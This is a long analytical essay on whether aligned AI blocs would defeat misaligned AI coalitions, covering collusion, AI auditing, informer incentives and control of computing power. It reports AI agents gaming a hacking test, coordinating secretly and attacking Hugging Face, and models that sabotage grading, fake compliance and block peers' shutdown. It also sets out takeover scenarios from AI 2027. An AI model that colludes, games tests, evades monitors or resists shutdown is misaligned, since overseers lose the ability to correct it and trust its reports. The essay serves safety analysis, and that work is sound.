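# Aligned against misaligned AI coalitions: would the side with more resources win?

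## The claim, its advocates and the premises it needs

Some researchers who expect AI systems to become very powerful also expect conflicts over them between groups that each include both AI systems and people. One hope based on this picture is that the well-intentioned group will win because it will hold most of the world's resources. Another is that many AI systems, answering to different owners, will keep one another in check whatever their owners intend. Critics dispute both hopes, which matter for practical choices, above all whether developers should share powerful AI widely or keep it under guard.

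In a hypothetical case, a company trains an AI system to run its investments and supply chains, but training unintentionally gives the system the goal of keeping and extending its own control over computer hardware. Nobody notices for a while, and the system earns a great deal of money for the people around it. When its conduct comes to light, some of them take its side: shareholders, a few executives, and a government that buys weapons designs from it. Together, the system and its backers control 1% of the world's resources, while everyone else, with AI systems that try to serve them, controls the other 99%. If the two sides come into conflict, which one gets to decide what happens afterwards?

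"Resources" here means anything that a holder can turn into power: computing hardware, money, energy, factories, weapons, access to important systems, and supporters. Each side is a coalition, or bloc, of AI systems, people and organisations that act together in a conflict. The AI in the small bloc is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves would want after thinking the matter through. An AI that carries out a tyrant's considered wishes is therefore aligned with the tyrant, so the 99% bloc could include people with cruel aims.

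The two AIs differ in their steering controls, meaning the training, built-in rules and human overseers that set and limit an AI's goals. In the large bloc these controls work, so engineers can retrain a system that misbehaves, and it doesn't resist. In the small bloc the training went wrong, and the backers may believe they are in charge even though they cannot change the system's goals.

The misaligned AI would fight over money and factories even if its eventual aims had nothing to do with either, because it first needs flexible influence, the kind of power that its holder can later use for many different ends. A data centre, for example, can run a bank's software one year and design drones the next. Two blocs with entirely different final goals can therefore want the same resources in the meantime and compete for them.

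### Two versions of the hope

The 99% figure doesn't specify how many actors hold those resources. If a single alliance holds the whole 99% and acts as one, the misaligned bloc faces an opponent 99 times its size, and the hope is that the good side will overpower the bad one. This can be called the majority version of the claim. It requires the larger bloc to be well-intentioned, because it assumes that the larger bloc will win.

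If 99 separate companies and governments instead hold 1% each, the misaligned bloc is as large as any one of its rivals and loses only if enough of them join forces against it. This is a multipolar world, in which several actors have comparable power, as opposed to a singleton, a single actor that makes the decisive choices. In a multipolar world, the hope doesn't require good intentions. For example, ten selfish blocs might each have a tenth of the world's resources and their own AI under their own steering controls. If one bloc tries to seize everything, the other nine stand to lose, and together they have nine times its resources. International relations scholars call this a balance of power, meaning that no actor can dominate because the others could combine to stop it. The balance version of the hope is that AI systems will end up in this position and stay there.

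If the majority version holds, people with aligned AIs control the future, whereas nobody does if the balance version holds. The balance version also leaves open whether ordinary people would fare well under the standoff.

### Who has argued for it

OpenAI began with both versions. Its founding statement of December 2015, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained the thinking to the journalist Steven Levy that same month. Musk said that some people favoured many AIs and others a few, and that "We think probably many is good" (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, 2015). Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread* quotes more of his answer, in which he said he had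 been worried about AI for some time and had settled with others on a non-profit with a strong focus on safety.

Altman gave the reason why numbers should help. Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI* quotes him asking for AI that anyone can use freely, "not a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He then compared the danger to Dr. Evil, the film villain. As the magazine printed his words to Levy, humans protect themselves against such people because most humans are good and "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements". He thought it far more likely that "many, many AIs" would contain the occasional bad actor in the same way. His conclusion that AI should be spread out, so that no one has far more power than the rest, belongs to the balance version, but his reason comes from the majority version. If AIs extend the wills of individual people, and most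 people are good, then most AIs will be on the right side.

Rivalry with Google was also a motive for founding OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would then be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). In February 2023 Musk complained on Twitter that he had meant OpenAI to be a non-profit "counterweight to Google" and that Microsoft now effectively controlled it (Fortune, 2023). Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both rejected that description of the partnership. The dispute is a small example of how an organisation founded to prevent the concentration of power can come to look like another centre of power to one of its founders.

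The science-fiction writer David Brin went further in 2023 and proposed organising the rivalry. In a WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argued that societies have restrained powerful people mainly by setting them against each other, as they do with competing firms or opposing lawyers, and that the same method could restrain AI. Humans may be too slow to catch a clever AI in a lie, but another AI might manage it. For that to work, each system would need a lasting identity, which Brin wanted to anchor in a particular piece of hardware so that others could check whom they were dealing with. AIs would also need rewards for exposing the misconduct of other AIs. The proposal depends very little on any individual system's character and heavily on the rules under which the systems compete.

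Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, has put the majority version most bluntly. In 2023 he argued on Twitter that there would be no hostile AI to fight, since a system would want to dominate only if somebody designed it to. He told TIME on 26 January 2024 that the choice was between keeping the technology secret and opening it up so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He favoured openness because society, "the good guys", should stay ahead, "and then it's my good AI against your bad AI". He gave the same answer for an AI that someone deliberately builds to dominate, and extended it to accidents. Whether an AI behaves badly through poor design or because someone wanted it to, he said, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as police and armies do with people.

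LeCun's "bad AI" thus covers both a misaligned system that nobody wanted and an obedient system serving a bad person, which the definitions above treat separately. He gives the same answer to both, and it depends on the good AIs being more capable at least as much as on there being more of them. In his account, the good AIs win because they are smarter, and they are smarter because open research moves faster than secret research.

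The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, told LeCun that open release could be very dangerous if attacking is easier than defending. LeCun replied that the evidence so far, including a RAND Corporation study of bioweapons, showed no real help to attackers from current systems, but he allowed that "future systems are a different story". Perrigo also said that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs would lack if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere and the police still function. When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun called guns a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI, and said the question was whether there is some way for AI to go right, given that there are millions of ways to build it badly.

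The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, contains a fuller version. LeCun said that many groups will build advanced AI and some will succeed in making it controllable. If another system goes rogue, he said, it will be "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He said future systems will optimise an explicit objective, and designers can write guardrails into it, such as obeying humans unless obedience would hurt other humans. He did not expect the guardrails to be right at first. Engineers took decades to make jet engines reliable by fixing one fault after another, and he expected AI to develop the same way.

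In LeCun's example of defence from that conversation, a foreign government builds an AI to persuade American voters, but it never reaches them because by then everyone deals with the digital world through a personal AI assistant. The hostile system has to talk to the assistant, which is at least as smart and filters out its message as a spam filter would. Fridman asked whether one system might leap so far ahead that it could fool the assistants too, and he brought up nuclear weapons, where it mattered a great deal who got them first. LeCun did not expect such a leap. He said that progress is continuous, that ideas leak, and that others copied AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, within three months. He was denying that anyone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others together.

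An older argument by LeCun, which Muehlhauser reproduced on his personal website, relies on the defenders' specialisation rather than on greater resources. If someone builds a malevolent general AI, the rest of the world can build a narrow AI whose only purpose is to destroy it. The narrow AI should win, "assuming they both have access to the same computational resources", because it can devote everything to the fight while its enemy must devote part of its effort to taking over the world. LeCun marked the passage as not really serious, but the idea that a takeover requires effort that defence does not is a real argument.

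LeCun has since left Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. In 2026 he put more emphasis on openness and human authority. In a conversation with a Google executive, he said of AI systems that surpass scientists, "We will still be their boss", and added that secrecy slows down whoever practises it (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). In a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week, he asked for a wide diversity of AI assistants for the same reasons that society needs a diverse press, and compared limits on access to "medieval obscurantism" (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He does not return to the idea of good AI fighting bad AI in either text. His argument for diversity in the speech is about culture and democracy, and he treats a handful of companies as the danger.

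In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun had "zero concerns" about this and similar cases, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he told Forlini, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test such systems. So he reads the incident as a containment failure that better engineering would have prevented, and he sees no sign that the AI had hostile aims of its own.

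### What has to be true

None of these advocates lists all their assumptions. They need at least six to conclude that the 99-to-1 scenario would lead to a good outcome for people.

1. The blocs are mixed: conflicts over AI do not set all the AIs against all the humans. The premise is necessary because the 99% disappears if AIs cooperate with one another against the people they are meant to serve, which is collusion, or if the same fault runs through many systems at once because they share weights, data or training methods, which is correlated misalignment.

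2. The aligned side holds most of the resources. Without this, the majority version predicts victory for the wrong bloc.

3. Resources translate into influence at roughly the same rate for both sides. A 99-fold advantage is worth little if the small bloc can do things with its share that the large bloc cannot match (the strategy-stealing assumption is that an equally large group of humans with aligned AI can always match them), or if the large bloc loses much of its share to the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or loss of capability that comes from making an AI aligned.

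4. Attack is not far cheaper than defence. This ratio of costs is the offence-defence balance, and if it tilts far enough, 1% of the world's resources may suffice to ruin what the other 99% would have to protect.

5. The balance lasts. Rivals that check one another for a year and then merge, or fall to whichever of them pulls ahead, have only postponed the singleton.

6. People benefit from it. AIs could hold each other in a perfectly stable standoff that leaves humans poor, powerless or dead, so stability alone does not deliver what the advocates are after.

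The two versions depend on these premises to different degrees. The majority version relies heavily on the second and third, but would mostly not need the fifth if victory came early and was decisive. The balance version doesn't need the second at all, which is much of its appeal. But it needs a stronger form of the first, in which the AIs are independent enough of one another that a fault in one leaves its rivals able to respond. It also depends fully on the sixth, since it doesn't claim that anyone in the balance means well.

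The earliest critics attacked the fourth premise. Within days of OpenAI's founding, Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, responded with a parable in which the world's elites, anxious that no country should monopolise the atomic bomb, send every household instructions for building one. Both hemispheres are destroyed within a week. This could have happened even if most households were full of decent people and had nearly all of the bombs.

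## Whether AIs would side with humans or with one another

In the 99-to-1 scenario, the large bloc keeps its advantage only while its AIs stay loyal to the people they work for. Those AIs could change sides together even if they all had different goals, as long as each expected to gain more from a deal with the other AIs than from staying loyal or bargaining with people.

### The case for an alliance of AIs against people

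Proposals like Brin's, to reward AIs for exposing one another, look most promising when training has given each AI a different unintended goal, because the AIs then have no reason to be loyal to one another. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues that setting such AIs against each other would still fail. He imagines several AIs of similar ability, all far more capable than people and none of which care about them.

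Ruthenis observes that enemies often cooperate against somebody weaker. Oligarchs who fear each other, for example, still exploit the same population. He thinks they manage this because the strong talk to each other more often and more precisely than they talk to the weak. Each round of talks gives those present another chance to improve their share, so after enough rounds the deal favours them at the expense of whoever was absent. AIs that can settle in seconds what takes people weeks of meetings would be present for nearly every round, so they would end up dividing what people own among themselves, even without any loyalty to each other.

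He illustrates this with a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play off two industrial nations that hate each other. The tribesman offers to lead one nation's forces into a trap in return for the other's protection. The offer is sensible, and the nation that receives it takes it seriously. But the two nations meet many times before he gets his next audience. During those talks his scheme leaks out, the rival makes a better offer, and the nations reach a deal that leaves the tribe worse off.

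A commenter under the essay objected that the colonial powers had mostly raced and fought each other, and that local peoples had picked sides, sometimes to real effect. In North America, for example, the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off through clever double-dealing, and the commenter did not claim that they generally had. The history seems to support both of them, since the colonisers rarely formed the united front that Ruthenis's argument predicts, and most of the colonised lost anyway. People would be better off if rival AIs courted them as allies than if they faced all the AIs at once, but they could still lose.

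The same commenter's more serious objection was that Ruthenis assumed every AI to be misaligned. If some AIs are at least partly aligned, the human interests they share give them an obvious reason to unite, and the misaligned ones would have to form a counter-coalition, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. That would produce mixed blocs. Ruthenis conceded that he had not answered the strongest version of the argument he was attacking, but maintained that plenty of people hold the weaker one. His case therefore applies to a world in which alignment has failed almost everywhere, as it might if most systems shared a training fault.

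Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that capable enough AIs could trust one another without frequent talks by reasoning about each other's code. Human conspirators have to rely on promises, and the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why promises break. Each conspirator does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Now suppose two programs can read each other's text, and each follows the rule "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, otherwise betray". They will cooperate with each other, and no traitor can exploit them, because a program written to betray them would have a different text. A less brittle rule, to cooperate after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate in return, lets programs with different texts cooperate too.

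Ruthenis describes two ways in which AIs might keep a pact with one another. One depends on their similarity. For any goal and situation, some action is best, so AIs should reason more alike as they get better at reasoning. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. If it decided to honour the pact, it could infer that the others would too, and if it planned to cheat, it could infer that the pact would fail. Humans could not join because they don't reason this way and can't simulate anyone who does.

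The other way is to build a successor. If one AI ranks outcomes by a score U₁ and another by a score U₂, they can design a third that maximises w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂ and hand it everything they control. They set the weight w, between 0 and 1, by bargaining. Once the successor is in charge, neither of the original AIs has the means to betray the other.

To build a joint successor, the AIs must be able to write down their own goals exactly and check that another system has the goals it is supposed to have, which people in this story have failed to do. Today's systems consist of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and reading those numbers reveals little about what a system will do. Each AI would also need to know that the code it inspects is the code its partner is running. Ruthenis, who says he knows this argument less well than the one from similarity, admits that each party might try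 to sabotage the successor during construction. He expects superintelligent systems to handle these problems at least as well as people handle treaties, perhaps with the help of cryptography. The argument is strongest for systems far more advanced than today's and much weaker for the first AIs capable of causing serious trouble.

*AI 2027*, a forecast in story form published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes two AIs making a deal at humans' expense. In one of its two endings, an American AI and a Chinese AI have each secretly escaped its government's control. A war could destroy what both AIs want, so they negotiate, while the two governments believe the AIs are arranging a peace treaty for them. Under the treaty, both countries install an AI that the two AIs designed together. Officials think it will keep the peace, but they have no way to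 check what they are installing. Its real goals are a compromise between those of its two designers, and once it no longer needs people, it kills nearly all of them.

In the other ending, the American developers slow down and rebuild their AI so that it is aligned. The Chinese AI is still misaligned and has less computing power. It makes a deal with the American side and cooperates in return for some resources in deep space. The same sort of system thus conspires against people or trades its help to some of them, depending on whether the stronger AI it negotiates with is loyal to any humans.

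### Why a conspiracy might leak

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued since 2019 that collusion among diverse AI systems is fragile. He thinks of advanced AI as many services that each do particular tasks, whereas Yudkowsky imagines a few lasting agents. To collude, systems have to recognise each other, agree on a plan and keep it secret. This is harder when they differ in training, knowledge and task, when they keep no memory of finished jobs, and when they can't tell a real invitation to collude from a test. Developers control these conditions. They can put the same question to several different systems and reward each for finding the others' errors, and a single honest answer may be enough to expose the dishonest ones.

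Another commenter on Ruthenis's essay described how this might look in ordinary software. A system receives a request that contains only the necessary fields, answers it and loses all memory of it. It might check the treatment plan of a patient in intensive care and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building. It would not know who had asked or whether anyone was watching, and it would have no spare running time to imagine bargains with other AIs. This defence is commercially weak because customers now pay for agents that remember, work for days and talk to other agents, which gives developers reasons to give up the conditions that make collusion hard.

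In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains how AIs might check other AIs. Developers could train an auditor to look for convincing evidence that another system's highly rated answer is misleading, so that the auditor succeeds only when it exposes a problem. They could train other systems purely to find and patch security holes. An AI with hidden aims might keep quiet about a hole in order to use it later, but a system rewarded in training only for reporting holes has much less reason to. It has even less reason if several such systems must each find something the others missed and none can predict what the others will notice.

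Karnofsky also says this could fail because the auditors might serve their own unintended aims better by keeping quiet about the most important problems they found. He suggests using systems different enough that they would find it hard to coordinate, including some with deliberately limited abilities, so that a powerful AI would have to fool a variety of weaker ones. Even an honest auditor may not help if people cannot follow the argument. He compares people in that position to an eight-year-old deciding which of two adults is lying about the other.

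Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thinks defensive technology would give people better odds than the *AI 2027* scenario allows. In the discussion of his reply to the scenario, one participant raised a further objection, asking why misaligned AIs would all deal with each other and never with some group of people. A single faction that went to the humans could inform on all the others. Humans can also say openly what they will offer, whereas the conspirators have to negotiate in secret.

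### When informing pays

A small example shows how much an AI's choice of side depends on the payoffs and probabilities. Two AIs are considering a joint takeover against one human group. Each values the whole prize at J, and they would split it equally, so each would get J/2 if the takeover succeeded. The human group promises a reward worth H to any AI that informs. If either AI informs, the takeover fails, and an AI that didn't inform gets nothing. The first AI assigns probability p to the second informing.

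If the first AI informs, it gets H. If it colludes, it expects (1 − p) × J/2. Informing is therefore better when

H > (1 − p) × J/2, or equivalently p > 1 − 2H/J.

If the joint prize is 100, each AI's share is 50. An AI offered 10 to inform then does better by informing only if the chance of betrayal is above 80%. The table shows how this threshold changes with other values.

| Human offer (H) | Joint prize of 40 | Joint prize of 100 | Joint prize of 200 |
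|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 75% | above 90% | above 95% |
| 10 | above 50% | above 80% | above 90% |
| 25 | at any chance | above 50% | above 75% |
| 60 | at any chance | at any chance | above 40% |

A small offer can therefore work if the partners distrust each other, but partners who trust each other completely will turn down anything below half the prize. The figures also depend on a takeover being certain to succeed if nobody informs. If it would succeed only half the time, colluding would be worth half as much, and smaller offers would be enough.

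Collusion becomes more fragile as more AIs join. Suppose ten AIs would share a prize of 100 equally, and each thinks that every other member has an independent 10% chance of informing. The chance that all nine others stay silent is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so each AI's share of 10 is worth only about 3.9 to it. An offer of 4 for informing would then beat collusion, whereas with two AIs and the same 10% chance, the offer would have to exceed 45. This illustrates Drexler's claim that collusion is fragile, but it assumes that the AIs decide independently. If they are copies that will all decide the same way, none of them can expect to inform while the others stay silent, or to stay silent while the others inform. Each compares the outcome if all collude with the outcome if all inform, so two copies will collude whenever H is below J/2. If Yudkowsky's argument about code holds, the same would be true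 of unlike systems, because the chance of betrayal would fall towards zero.

Much of the Buterin discussion was about how large these quantities would be. The participant who raised the informer point thought that people could make more believable offers because they have courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding. An AI plotting a takeover is by definition planning to break the law and lie, so its partners have little reason to believe its promises. Revolutionary movements often turn on themselves for the same reason. Not everyone would have to agree to pay, because a few people with enough money could make an offer. The offer needn't be enormous if the AI values additional resources less as it gets more, since it might then value a modest, secure fortune nearly as much as half the world.

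The other side replied that an AI that values additional resources just as much however many it already has would want a large share of everything. People are unlikely to make a credible offer of that much, and giving it up would also be a serious loss. One participant put the chance that people would make such offers at under 50%, even if the offers would prevent a takeover. A few individuals would also struggle to give an AI lasting benefits, such as legal rights, because a later government could take them back. The conspirators could avoid depending on one another's promises by arranging for each of them to hold some real power after the takeover.

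An informer also has to convince somebody, and when AIs accuse each other, people may be unable to tell which of them is misaligned. The first participant answered that some evidence is clear enough for anybody, such as a record of a system trying to copy itself out of its developer's control. Careful conspirators would avoid plans that leave such records, but this would narrow their choices. By the end he had accepted that superintelligent AIs would probably become good at making useful deals with each other, and that people might not. Informers are probably most useful while people can still check what they are told, and become less useful as the AIs become more capable than people.

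### Divisions on the human side

People also have to hold together. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, modelled this for a conflict between people who want to keep AI from replacing human workers and those who want to deploy it without limits. Their mathematics applies to any two sides. One side is split into m equal parts and the other into n, and s is the second side's total strength divided by the first's. The parts stand in a line and fight one battle at a time, and each victory moves the front by one place until one side has lost all its ground. The chance of winning a battle depends on the relative size of the two parts fighting it. With x = sm/n, the first side's chance of winning the whole conflict is

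q = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ),

or m/(m + n) when x equals 1. If the opponent is twice as strong as the people resisting it, so that s = 2, the formula gives people these chances:

| | Opponent united | Opponent in ten parts |
|---|---|---|
| People united | 33% | 80% |
| People in ten parts | 5% | 0.1% |

Splitting the opponent greatly helps people if they are united. If both sides are split into ten parts, the odds in each battle are two to one against people, who must win ten more battles than they lose. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best against a strong enough opponent, and that a side's chance of winning falls to zero as it splits into more parts.

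Unity matters far less against a weak opponent. In the 99-to-1 scenario (s = 1/99), a united majority wins 99% of the time, and a majority split into ten parts wins almost always, since the small bloc would have to beat the parts one after another. The majority's chances fall sharply only when its parts become much smaller than the enemy. With 200 parts, it wins about half the time. In the model, however, a side that wins a battle gains ground but no strength. If a misaligned bloc absorbed each victim's computers and factories, it would grow with each victory, and early disunity would hurt its opponents much more.

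Park and Tegmark then ask when the members of a side will agree to unite. Uniting costs each member c at the start, and victory brings a benefit b in every later period, which the member discounts at a rate r. Any member can veto the merger. If it would reduce the number of parts from m₀ to m₁, a member refuses when

(b/c) × (q(m₁) − q(m₀)) / (eʳ − 1) < 1.

If a human side split in two faces an undivided opponent with twice its total strength, merging the two parts raises its chance of winning from 24% to 33%. A member who discounts the future at 5% a year would give up at most about 1.9 years' worth of the benefits of victory to bring about the merger. At a discount rate of 50% a year, that falls to less than two months' worth.

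The inequality gives five reasons why people might refuse to unite. The short-sighted care too little about later years. The naive underestimate what they stand to lose. Defeatists think defeat is certain and complacent people think victory is, so both believe their contribution would change nothing. Collaborators, such as the shareholders and the government that sided with the AI in the 99-to-1 scenario, expect to gain if the other side wins, so they will refuse even when uniting requires no sacrifice. Park and Tegmark match each attitude to public statements by leaders of the AI industry, citing LeCun's question why anyone debates human-level AI when machines can't yet match a dog as an example of complacency. They add that such statements don't prove that the leaders intend to divide anyone.

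An AI that wanted human allies could try to influence all five attitudes. It could also pay people, just as people could pay an AI to inform. If both sides recruit this way, each bloc would include both humans and AIs, though most of the AIs would not necessarily side with people.

### What AI agents have done so far

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 left a detailed record of AI agents working together against their instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a reconstruction of the attack, made over six days at OpenAI from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

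OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. It meant the agents to work in isolation. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another, and within hours more than 50 agents were using a shared message board. About 1,200 had used it by 13 July, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

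Some agents followed orders from others. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that the rest could learn from them. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for the group's sake, but agreed after others urged it to. The investigators noticed no free-riding and very few explicit trades. They had an AI classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels carefully. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one called it malicious and did not take part.

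This partly supports Ruthenis, because the isolation that Drexler's defence relies on broke down at a leading company, and agents that had never met were cooperating within hours. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising such boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have done so too. But the agents, though built largely on the same model, showed no sign of simply knowing what the others would do. They argued, overwrote each other's work and mistook each other's identities. They still needed the ordinary tools of parties who can't read each other's minds. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to use digital signatures to prove who they were.

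About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Copies have the same training and much the same habits, so collusion is easiest among them. The agents even shared a mistake, spending days trying to deceive a scorer that they thought would read their transcripts, when OpenAI was running no such check and a simple cheat they found early on would have worked. They also had no reason to compete, because one agent's passing score did not lower another's. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they took orders so readily. The attack shows that AIs can find a channel and keep up a joint effort for days, even against precautions. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also show some cooperation across models, though both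 models came from the same developer. The attack cannot show whether rival companies' systems with opposed goals would trust each other to divide a prize, or whether one of them would accept a human offer to inform on the others.

The investigation also unintentionally tested AI auditing. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents. These often took on the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious and deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious or deceptive. A second, which the investigators asked to review the case, said the first might have overstated its seriousness, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators did not catch either agent lying but could not rule it out. Karnofsky's Cold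 Takes proposal calls for auditors that differ from the systems they audit and have their own incentives to find fault, but these auditors were copies of one of the models under investigation.

In a shorter account under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans and aimed most of their deception at the scorer. They were cheating on a test together. Although this led them to attack a real company, it falls short of agreeing to take power from people.

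Experiments with other developers' models make it less likely that this behaviour is peculiar to OpenAI's. Researchers at the University of California tested eight models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, for what they call peer-preservation. They placed each model in a fictional AI company and gave it a job, such as grading another model or managing the files that stored it. Fortune (2026) reports that doing the job faithfully would get the other model shut down. According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), all eight models sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, though nobody had told them to. They slipped errors into their work, interfered with shutdown, pretended to comply, or tried to copy the other model to safety. They did so even for peers they recognised as uncooperative, and more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99%. The highest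 rate Gizmodo gives is 99.7%, for Google's Gemini 3 Flash interfering with the shutdown of a peer with which it had a good relationship.

This is a problem for Karnofsky's auditors, since a model that inflates another's grades is failing at the work he has in mind for it. It is weaker evidence that AIs would ally against people. The fictional company was called OpenBrain, the name of the leading American AI company in *AI 2027*, and a model trained on that story might have taken the name as a cue. The models also had no reward to divide, and they gave up little beyond the task itself by protecting a peer. In a second article, Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting either "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like AI solidarity. AI solidarity would exclude humans, but a model with a general aversion to harming others should also be reluctant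 to join a plot against people.

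## Whether the aligned side would hold most of the resources

The large bloc's 99% is a count of what its members own. If a company owns a data centre but the AI running in it would help the other side, those computers belong in the other side's total as soon as a conflict begins. How much of the 99% is at risk this way depends mostly on whether AI systems go wrong one at a time or many at once.

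### Ownership, control and loyalty

A company can hold a computer by legally owning it, with a title that courts will enforce. It can also hold a computer by having operational control, which means it can start the machine, stop it or give it different work. Someone renting the machine often has this control when the owner does not. In a conflict over AI, it also matters whether the system running on the machine is loyal, meaning whether it would still obey people if doing so stopped serving its own goals. Owners may not find out for years, because a disloyal system that is waiting for a better moment does the same work as a loyal one.

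Suppose the world's computing power totals 100 points. Aligned humans own 99 and the misaligned bloc owns 1, but 30 of the 99 points run a model that would defect given a good opportunity. If it defects, the split becomes 69 to 31, and the aligned side goes from having 99 times its enemy's computing power to about 2.2 times, although no hardware has been sold or seized. Each defecting point narrows the gap by two, since one side loses it and the other gains it. The two sides would be equal if 49 points defected, and beyond that the misaligned side would have the majority while humans still legally owned 99 points.

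Operational control can recover some of the loss. If engineers cut power to the machines that make up half of the 30 points before the model locks them out, the split is 69 to 16, with 15 points idle. Loading a trustworthy model onto the idle machines would make it 84 to 16. But the engineers have to notice the defection in time, and they need another model that can do the work. If the defector was the only system good enough to run the power grid or the factories, switching it off would also hurt the people who relied on it.

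### Who holds the computing power

Ownership and use already diverge in the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Its estimates of what five leading developers were using in December 2025 have wide margins of error:

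| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The owners of the world's AI computing power are a different and more concentrated group. By Epoch AI's count, which does not capture every owner, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

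Several parties can share control of a single chip. Amazon runs Anthropic's Claude models on its own machines for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer "may lack operational control" over such hardware, because it cannot reassign the machines to its own research. Amazon owns the chip, Amazon and its customer decide what job it does, and Anthropic's training determines how the model would behave in a crisis. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a large data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. If the two companies ended up in opposing blocs, each would have some control over the same data centre.

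Thirty percentage points would have been a large share for one developer's systems to run at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 10 to 15% of the AI computing power then in operation, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were using about 20 to 30%. All five leading developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image generators and other uses. A defection as large as the one in the example would therefore have required a fault shared by several competing companies' systems at that time.

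This could change within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI describes a simplified case in which two developers together start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the world each year. They have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. At the same relative pace, a single developer with 12% would pass 30% in a little over three years. It wouldn't use all of that to run one model, though. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about equally between serving customers and research.

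Developers have little control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer cannot switch off other people's copies, and anyone who downloads one can retrain it to ignore its built-in rules. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models released since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap seems wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months in its tests of previous open-weight models.

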